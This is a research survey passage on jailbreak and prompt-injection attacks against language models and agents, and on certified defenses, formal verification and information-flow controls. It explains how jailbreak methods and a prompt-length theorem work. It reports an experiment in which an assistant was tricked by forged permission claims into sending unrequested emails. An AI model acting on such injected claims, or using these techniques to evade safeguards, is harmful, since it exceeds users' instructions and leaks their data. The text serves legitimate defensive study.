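For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The exact binomial formula above requires only about 0.70, although Lin and colleagues call their bound tight. More seriously, the theorem proves nothing about α, which depends on the attack. Lin and colleagues measure success against known attacks, so the word "guaranteed" in their title rests on an empirical assumption, and the method has no certified radius in tokens.

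Their experiments are still a useful comparison. Each cell of the table gives the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines many jailbreak strategies, followed by accuracy on benign instructions.

| Model | No defense | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM | Disrupt-and-Rectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 80% / 38.1% | 37% / 19.3% | 52% / 19.8% | 38% / 36.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31% / 36.6% | 14% / 17.2% | 24% / 17.0% | 1% / 33.6% |
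| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% / 61.6% | 34% / 34.4% | 53% / 31.3% | 38% / 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% / 63.2% | 40% / 47.2% | 56% / 44.0% | 31% / 61.2% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify keeps most of the model's usefulness, but on three of the four models the attack still works about a third of the time. A version of PAIR aimed directly at the defended models succeeded on 2% to 22% of requests. An answer takes 7.7 seconds with ten copies, up from 0.7 seconds with one. All four models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

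### Can a long enough prompt draw out any behaviour?

The defenses so far surround a model with extra checks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training alone could make a model safe against every prompt. They treat the model as a probability distribution over texts that mixes a badly behaved part P₋ with a well-behaved part P₊:

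$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The parts might come from different kinds of training text, such as abusive forums and polite letters. An attacker can bring out the bad part, P₋, by writing a prompt in its style. By Bayes' rule, each sentence typical of P₋ makes it more likely that the whole text comes from P₋, and the model continues the text accordingly. Each sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average, where β measures how different the two parts are. After n sentences, the odds have grown from about α to about αe^(βn), so a long enough prompt makes them large, however small α is.

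For the theorem, every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1. If the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number γ after every prompt, then a prompt of

$$n=\frac1\beta\Big(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln 4\Big)$$

sentences can push the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Suppose that α is two in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough.

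Training a model to refuse lowers α, but the benefit is only logarithmic. Making the bad part a thousand times less likely adds 0.7 sentences in this example. Generating 100 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds about half a sentence. Refusal training may even backfire if it makes the bad part more distinct. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times as large in a chat model as in the same model before that training, but they present this effect only as a conjecture.

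The theorem's mixture assumption requires more than a nonzero chance of misbehaving, although Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour with nonzero probability. A model that misbehaves in one sentence out of a billion, at random and regardless of the prompt, has a positive probability of misbehaving, but no prompt makes it more likely to. The theorem doesn't apply to this model. P₋ must keep misbehaving over texts of any length while its weight α stays fixed, but the model's chance of misbehaving in n sentences in a row is 10⁻⁹ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

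Real language models adapt to the text they have read, so the assumption is plausible for behaviours that resemble a personality. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in for P₋, a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned to be disagreeable. Prompts written by this copy made the original chat model disagreeable after about three sentences, as the formula predicts. The team got similar results for anti-immigration statements. These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a model will give accurate instructions for a weapon, which requires knowledge as well as a tone.

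Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length can block the construction in the proof. But the formula gives a length that is sufficient for the attack, and a shorter prompt might also work, so a length limit doesn't certify the model. A limit of two or three sentences would also make most models useless.

The theorem therefore limits what training can achieve only when the training leaves a persistent bad part in the model. It doesn't rule out training that removes that part completely, and it doesn't cover outside filters or defenses that change the model's internal calculations as it runs.

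### Measuring what an attack costs

Most defenses against jailbreaks have no certificate, and their record resembles that of early image defenses. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, including some against prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. They adapted their methods to each defense, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with over 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original tests had usually found success rates near zero.

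Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how hard each defense was to break. They argue that a defense that can be broken with a day of computing on a GPU cluster is not secure in the way encryption is. A developer may still want to know whether a jailbreak takes seconds or months, since the effort required deters some attackers.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this effort in arithmetic operations, which puts very different attacks on one scale. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and calculating a gradient adds about 4NL. They compared GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made templates, such as role-play and encoded text, on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts per request. The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack had succeeded on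 half of the requests.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then trained on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
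| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

An attacker can choose whichever method takes the least effort, so the smallest figure in each row matters most. By that measure, the final version of Tulu 3 takes half as much effort to break as the version two training stages earlier. Extra safety training made Qwen3 only slightly harder to break with templates, and it made GCG more effective against the model.

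The effect of size on resistance is also smaller than it looks. GCG needs 20 times as much computation against the 7B Qwen2.5 model as against the 0.5B one, but this is mostly because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 14 times as many operations. With templates, the increase is only 2.8-fold.

None of these amounts would stop a determined attacker. Running ten template or PAIR attempts on each of the 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took about one to three minutes per request. The models are small, and "not reached" means only that ten steps were too few. A better attack could also lower the figures.

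## Can a whole language model be formally verified?

The jailbreak defenses in the previous section add filters and votes around a language model. Formal verification, described earlier for image classifiers, would instead prove a property of the model itself. Published results exist for models up to about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but they mostly cover input changes smaller than replacing one word.

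### Why attention is hard to bound

Language models are transformers, networks that alternate ordinary layers with attention layers. An attention layer has several heads. Each head turns every token into a query q, a key k and a value v, which are lists of numbers. To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token j it can see, and returns a weighted average of their values:

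$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_jv_j.$$

Here d is the length of q and k. The second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the keys both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products of two unknown numbers. Suppose q and k are single numbers between −1 and 1. Since (q + 1)(1 − k) is never negative, qk is at most q − k + 1. Swapping q and k gives a second bound, k − q + 1. Either bound alone allows values up to 3, but their average is exactly 1, the true maximum of qk.

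An earlier verifier always used the first kind of bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) lets an optimiser choose the best mixture of bounds for each product. On six-layer classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, this made the largest certified change up to 3.6 times as large. The certified change affected only one word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.

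Researchers disagree about which part of attention causes the difficulty. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes it to softmax, but its method finds the exact worst case of the softmax step once each score has a known range. Raising a token's score moves the weighted average towards that token's value. To make the average as large as possible, an attacker sets the scores of all tokens with values above some cut-off to their maximum and the rest to their minimum, so a verifier only has to try each cut-off.

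The product is the harder part. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proved that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard when the query varies and tokens range over boxes, even with only two tokens. There is an efficient algorithm when the query is fixed. The problem is also easy if the attacker must choose each token from a list, which is closer to what a real attacker does. But this result covers only one head. After the first attention layer, the vector at each position mixes information from many tokens, so the possibilities no longer form short separate lists.

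Ataei also built a certificate whose error shrinks with the square of the allowed change. On the heads of GPT-2, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN, the method behind the leading image verifiers. A whole model contains many such heads in sequence, with other operations in between. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that softmax and the normalisation layers use exponentials and divisions, which exact solvers based on linear arithmetic can't represent. Verifiers of standard transformers therefore rely on sound but incomplete bounds, which get looser with each layer.

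### Verifying GPT-2

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-2 small. It has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition. They allowed every number in every token's embedding to change by up to a fixed radius. Some checks tested whether the model's next token stays the same, and others whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token. The last column shows how often attacks failed, which is an upper limit on how often any sound method could certify the result.

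| Model | What must stay the same | Radius | Certified | Attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Positive or negative label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 small | Top attention target, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | Top attention target, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium | Top attention target, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 small | Next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
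| GPT-2 small | Next token, full vocabulary | 0.002 | 40.0% | not given |

Only the first-layer results are fully proved. For the rest, Zhang and colleagues replace the stack of layers with a linear approximation plus an error term. Their proven bound on this error was at least 75 times as large as the error estimated from samples on a four-layer test model, so they use the sampled estimate multiplied by a safety factor, which is 2 for the next-token checks. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but this is a test rather than a proof, so the next-token results are not certificates in the sense used for images.

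The regions are also tiny. In Zhang and colleagues' calibration, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the region around a prompt contains no other text that a user could type. Even a full proof would not show whether changing one word changes the model's answer.

Checking real texts one by one is impractical. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case. The paper recommends limiting the claim to a set of texts with a compact description, such as all strings that match a pattern. It rejects limiting the model's Lipschitz constant, partly because this forces attention to spread its weight and stops the model from picking out a single token.

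GPT-2 may not remain the largest model in this field for long. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT models.

### A box of embeddings is not a meaning

The main language benchmark in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, requires verifying only a small classifier, not the language model that produces its input. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into an embedding, which for this benchmark has 30 numbers. A separate network with 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters then classifies the embedding. One of the benchmark's two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer honestly.

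For each sentence, the benchmark uses variants with changed characters or words and paraphrases written by another language model. It embeds all of these and takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. There are 1,080 such queries, nearly a third of the competition's main track.

A proof of this kind covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase can land outside it. Suppose the designers embed 20 variants of a sentence, a new paraphrase comes from the same source, and the 30 numbers vary independently. For each number, the chance that the new value is neither the highest nor the lowest of the 21 is 19/21. The chance that the paraphrase lies inside the box is therefore

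$$\left(\tfrac{19}{21}\right)^{30}\approx 5\%.$$

With 100 variants, it is still only 55%. Real embeddings aren't independent, so the true figures may be higher, but an attacker will look for wordings the designers didn't think of. The box can also be too large and contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the certified label is wrong.

A proof about sentences would have to show that Sentence-BERT maps every sentence with a given meaning into the box. Nobody has a formal description of that set of sentences, and Sentence-BERT is a transformer, so attention would again make verification difficult. Verified classifiers have been proposed as filters for larger systems, but the guarantee covers only the filter's last step, not the text that enters it.

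Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the set of texts more precisely. Like the word-substitution proofs described earlier, they start from a list of synonyms for each word, but they enclose the embeddings in the smallest convex region instead of a box. But when they replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. No sound verifier can certify the prediction in those cases, however good its bounds are. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a different word can call for a different continuation, so checking whether the next token changed is a poor test of whether the meaning did.

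### Proofs built from an explanation

General verifiers don't use what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers, could supply that knowledge and so shorten proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on transformers with one attention layer, trained to output the largest of a few numbers.

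Suppose such a model reads four numbers between 0 and 63. Running it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, proves its exact accuracy. If the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a program can instead calculate the 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention scores between possible pairs of numbers, then check that copying still works when the other inputs draw as much attention as possible away from the largest. This takes far less computation, but the resulting lower bound may be below the model's true accuracy, because the inputs that most disrupt the attention may not be the ones that most disrupt the copying.

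The bound stays valid even if the explanation is wrong, because the program calculates it from the model's actual weights. A bad explanation only makes the bound weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, and reports that faithful ones lead to tighter bounds and shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs.

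"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies the main obstacle as small errors with no structure that an explanation could use. Suppose an explanation of the model leaves out 100 terms, each of them 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for a sum as large as 1. In a deep network, such allowances grow from layer to layer until the bound is useless.

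Later work handles larger models by proving narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses exact fractions to verify a GPT-2-scale circuit, a part of the computation responsible for one behaviour. It checks each prompt on a fixed list separately. It also calculates how far the circuit's final internal values could move before the chosen token changed, but this does not measure the effect of changing the prompt.

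Ladner and Althoff verify explanations of how a model works. Researchers often read a model's "features" from a simpler stand-in network, and a small rewording can change which features appear. In one example, swapping in a synonym changed a request's most active features from "cultivating a pathogen" to "workplace culture". Ladner and Althoff bound how far the stand-in can deviate from the part of the model it imitates. They did this for individual layers of several models, including the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Training the stand-in for one GPT-2 layer to be verifiable cut this bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20.

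One proposed way to verify a whole model is to verify each block separately, then prove that every possible output of one block lies within the region already verified for the next. For GPT-2, the verified regions are still too small for this proof, by a factor of about five at the sixth layer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a perfect proof that a model's answer stays the same would not show that the answer is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees about the consequences of what an AI system does. Their approach has three parts:

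- A world model describes how the system's actions can affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, suppose an AI system recommends insulin doses. In the world model, each unit lowers a patient's blood sugar by 1 to 3 points, and the specification is that the level must never fall below 4. If the level is 10, two units can lower it to 4 at worst, so the verifier approves that dose. Three units could lower it to 1, so the verifier rejects that dose.

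An obvious objection is that the proof is about the world model, not the patient. Someone who has just exercised may react more strongly than the model predicts, which would make the approved dose dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, and should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. If the designer allows for a drop of up to 5 points per unit, the verifier approves only one unit, which is safer but may be too little treatment. This reply is reasonable for a narrow task but much weaker for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what people do after reading its answers. If the world model were conservative enough to cover all their reactions, the verifier would reject most useful answers.

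The specification can be wrong too. "Never give harmful advice" is harder to specify formally than a limit on blood sugar. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that programs for translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. A proof based on a mistranslated specification gives false assurance. Experts can write specifications by hand for limited settings, so this objection also applies mainly to guarantees for general assistants.

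A third objection is that verifiers can't handle large networks, but the proposal doesn't always need a proof about the network. In the insulin example, the verifier checks the recommended dose, regardless of how the network arrived at it. The survey found that monitoring a system while it runs is the only approach already used in production, though its guarantees cover just one step or a few. In one study of AI agents, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete tasks safely.

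AI may also reduce the work of writing proofs. Ladner and Althoff, for instance, used AI tools to write their proofs in Lean. But a proof can't show that its world model is accurate or that its specification captures what people want, so progress in theorem proving doesn't remove the first two objections.

### Estimating rare failures

A developer who can't prove that a model never fails can still estimate how often it does. Suppose the developer tests a million prompts drawn at random from normal use and finds no bad output. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about three in a million. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. This guarantee holds for a network of any size, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day could have a failure rate within this limit and produce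 about 3,000 bad outputs daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make unlikely events certain to happen eventually.

Importance sampling estimates much smaller rates by drawing risky prompts more often and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a certain word occurs in one prompt in a million, and a tenth of the prompts that contain it cause a bad output. The true rate is one in ten million. If the tester draws 1,000 prompts and includes the word in half of them, about 50 will fail. Each failure counts as only 2/1,000,000, because the word is 500,000 times as common in the sample as in normal use. The estimate is

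$$\frac{50}{1{,}000}\times\frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several methods on small transformers with eight kinds of input, and two forms of importance sampling had the lowest average errors. However, the tester has to know which prompts are risky or search for them. The 2026 paper found that, for the rarest outputs, the search often turns up no prompt that triggers them. The estimate then drops to zero, which does not bound the true rate.

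Even a correct bound on the average rate gives little protection against an attacker, who doesn't draw prompts at random. Let D be the distribution of normal prompts and A the distribution of prompts someone actually sends. If A makes no prompt more than c times as likely as D does, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim A}[\text{bad output}]\;\le\;c\,\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{bad output}].$$

If no prompt becomes more than c times as common, the failure rate is at most c times as high. This bound covers modest changes in how people use the model, such as when c is 10. But an attacker can send the same carefully chosen prompt every time. If that prompt has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ in normal use, c is 10³⁰ and the bound is useless.

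The cryptographic backdoors described earlier are the extreme case, since no realistic amount of random sampling would reveal them.

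## Can an agent be guaranteed against injected instructions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read email, fetch web pages or send money. A prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, can make it use these tools to harm the user. Nobody can yet prove that a large model will ignore injected instructions, and Nasr and colleagues broke some defenses against prompt injection.

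An agent's model can only request a tool call. An ordinary program carries out the call and can block it. A proof can therefore assume that the model follows every instruction the attacker writes, and cover only what the program permits. The program follows fixed rules, so it is much easier to reason about than a network with billions of weights.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so that the text could no longer act as a command. Trying to recognise malicious input had not solved the problem.

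### One email, with and without a fence

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small example of how this works for an agent. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and writes the summary. It has one tool for reading the inbox and another, Fetch, for fetching web pages.

The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's website, with the account number in the address. The model follows the instruction, the program requests the page, and the attacker reads the number in the website's log, while Alice still gets her summary.

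Now the agent also has a monitor, a program that allows or refuses each tool call. The monitor permits both tools at first, but stops permitting Fetch as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol calls this a fence. The model again tries to fetch the page, but the monitor refuses the call, so nothing reaches the attacker. This argument doesn't depend on how the email is worded or how the model was trained.

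An agent's tools must be restricted before it reads any untrusted text. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, instructions injected in the email can make it send the secret while it still has the tool. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret is still too late, because the agent can already have sent whatever else was in its memory.

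Alice loses nothing here, because a summary doesn't require Fetch. But if she had asked for a reply to the email, a fence that removed the sending tool would have blocked the reply too. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, reduce this loss by letting an agent act after reading untrusted text, as long as the text did not influence the choice of action.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and it writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but cannot call tools.

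Suppose Alice asks the agent to send Bob a summary of some meeting notes. The planning model writes a program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails the result to Bob. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program. Instructions hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but they can't add a second email, because the program was complete before either model saw the notes.

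An attacker could still do harm through the data. If the program looked up Bob's address in the notes, for example, the attacker could have put a different address there. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. If only Alice and Bob may read the notes, a summary of them inherits that restriction, and a suitable policy stops the interpreter from sending it to anyone else.

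The usual benchmark for such systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. CaMeL completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. *ToolFence* (2026) ran CaMeL independently on AgentDojo and found it much slower than defenses that only filter text or add instructions to the prompt.

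CaMeL's designers don't claim to protect the text itself, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary. They also found ways for information to leak through the program's behaviour. In a simple case from Dongol, the program queries the quarantined model and sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both messages are harmless constants, but if the answer depends on Alice's private notes, the choice between them reveals one bit about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

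### FIDES labels the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES lets the model choose each step as it goes instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. The program labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

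The program then enforces two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the model chose it based on trusted data. It may send information only to people allowed to read it.

In an ordinary agent, these rules would block too much, because a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted and the agent could take no consequential action after reading it. FIDES instead stores the email in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can still instruct the program to forward the variable's contents to Alice.

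For some tasks, the agent needs information from the email. If Alice wants a calendar entry whenever someone asks for a meeting, FIDES can have a quarantined model read the email and answer only yes or no. An attacker may cause a false yes, but can't use that answer to send the agent any other instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the share of tasks completed in runs without attacks and the number of injections that succeeded in runs with attacks.

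| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES without the rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

These rules stop every attack, and hiding untrusted data recovers some of the tasks the rules block, but the remaining loss is still 34 percentage points. Part of that loss occurs because the model often mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. CaMeL's loss of seven points is not directly comparable, because it was measured with a stronger model, o3, and different policies.

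The zero also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Anyone deploying such a system must choose the labels without knowing the attacks, and an attacker can use any field wrongly marked as trusted.

Even with correct labels, the guarantee doesn't prevent every leak. Costa and colleagues proved a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if two runs start with the same public data and make the same tool calls in the same order, they write the same data to public places, even if their secrets differ. But the secrets may influence which calls the agent makes, and an attacker who sees those calls can learn something from them. Preventing this would mean banning almost every public action after the agent has read a secret.

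### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

Some disclosures are intentional, which makes a leak hard to define. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who emails a meeting request. The strictest standard, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on Alice's data. Her agent fails this standard even without an injection, since an attacker can get her calendar by asking for a meeting. Alice could list what the agent may release, but she would need a new list for every task.

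Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, published in November 2026, instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Two values s₁ and s₂ of the secret data leak from an agent if some input lets the attacker tell the run with s₁ from the run with s₂. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair,

$$(s_1,s_2)\text{ leaks from the agent}\;\Longrightarrow\;(s_1,s_2)\text{ leaks from the reference agent}.$$

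Without the fence, Alice's email summariser fails this test because an injection reveals whether her account number is 1111 or 2222, while the reference agent never fetches a page and so reveals nothing. The calendar agent passes if an injected email makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent with a meeting request. It fails if the injection also makes it send a password reset code, because no email makes the reference agent do that.

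The definition can be too permissive. Suppose an agent's job is to tell people whether a guessed PIN is right. An attacker can distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair. An injection that reveals the whole PIN therefore satisfies the definition, even though a legitimate user learns only whether one guess was right. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that rejects this case.

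### The fence theorem and its limits

Dongol's main theorem generalises the example of Alice's email. The agent is relatively secure for every plan if, when it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection can call. The theorem also holds under the stricter definition.

The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. Until the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instructions, so both agents do the same things. After that read, every injected call is to a tool that the monitor has withdrawn. The monitor blocks the call, the attacker sees nothing, and the reference agent waits. Both agents then take the next step of the plan and get the same response from the monitor, so the attacker receives the same messages from both. Dongol produced the proofs with the help of Claude Code, and the proof checker Isabelle verified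 all of them.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Each injection makes the model attempt a single tool call. An injected program with several steps could overwrite a value that the plan later sends, so the secret would leave in a permitted message.
- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. They can't depend on the secrets or the monitor's answers, although the content of an injected call can.
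- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A version that covers timing also requires that the secrets don't affect the plan's course.
- The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injections forever.
- Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refusals.

The framework doesn't cover the usual kind of agent, whose model chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one, because such an agent has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. It also doesn't cover most side channels, or tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

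The definition also doesn't cover actions that leak nothing. If an injection makes the agent delete Alice's files without revealing anything to the attacker, the agent can still count as relatively secure. A fence would stop the deletion if it withdrew the tool for deleting files, but other monitors might allow it.

Relative security also doesn't require the agent to be useful. A monitor that refuses every call passes the test, since the reference agent has the same monitor and can't act either. Dongol's model of CaMeL's data tracking has a similar problem. It is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but only because it also refuses the honest reply.

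### When the attacker lies instead of giving orders

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object that many attacks contain no instructions. Suppose an agent pays travel refunds that the department head has approved, and an email says "this request has been approved by the department head". An agent that ignores such emails will refuse legitimate refunds, and one that believes them will pay fraudulent ones.

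They turn this into a theorem. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after all its checks, one in which paying is right and one in which an attacker has made up the approval. The agent has the same information in both, so it pays with the same probability p. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{pays the false claim}]+\Pr[\text{refuses the true claim}]=p+(1-p)=1,$$

and at least one of these errors has a probability of ½ or more. Like the Defense Trilemma, the theorem describes a conflict between stopping attacks and serving legitimate requests, but it doesn't assume that anything is continuous.

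The theorem is correct but applies only where two such situations look the same to the agent. If the department head signs approvals cryptographically, the agent can check the signature and tell the situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but argue that attackers can invent endless kinds of claims while each check covers only some of them. The theorem proves impossibility only for decisions that rest on unverifiable claims, so the "always" in the paper's title is stronger than the proof supports.

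The experiments show how easily false claims mislead models. A language model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for a summary or another task that required no reply. The attacks made the assistant send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message in which the user gave permission. Of the most effective emails, 63.3% also worked on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

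This assistant relied on its own judgement, with no outside program to restrict it. CaMeL would have prevented these unauthorised emails because a plan for summarising the inbox contains no sending step, and a fence that withdrew the sending tool would also have stopped them. The 96.7% figure is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement, but it doesn't contradict the proofs.

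The fence theorem and the contextual argument are compatible because relative security limits what an injection can reveal, while the contextual argument is about whether an action is justified. Suppose the refund agent's fixed plan is to read the email and pay if it reports an approval. The reference agent, which ignores instructions but can't check facts, also pays a fraudulent claim, so the lie doesn't make the refund agent less secure than its reference, even though the payment is wrong. If a fence withdraws the payment tool when the agent reads the email, p becomes 0 and the agent pays neither fraudulent nor genuine claims.

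A model can become more resistant to indirect prompt injection and still accept unverifiable claims of authorisation. A review of Anthropic's system card for two 2026 models, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection improved, but lists accepting such claims as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1.

### Tests of defenses around the model

Researchers have attacked defenses of this kind much less than defenses inside the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. On part of AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to persuade the rule-writing model to relax its rules succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and disguising the injected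 instruction to get past the rule-writing model probably made it less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and required about 15 times as many model calls.

Benchmarks may make these defenses look more useful than they are. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defenses of various kinds on tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads. None combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Defenses that isolate the model from untrusted text do better on older benchmarks, which contain few such tasks. According to Costa and colleagues, the right steps depend on what the agent reads in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

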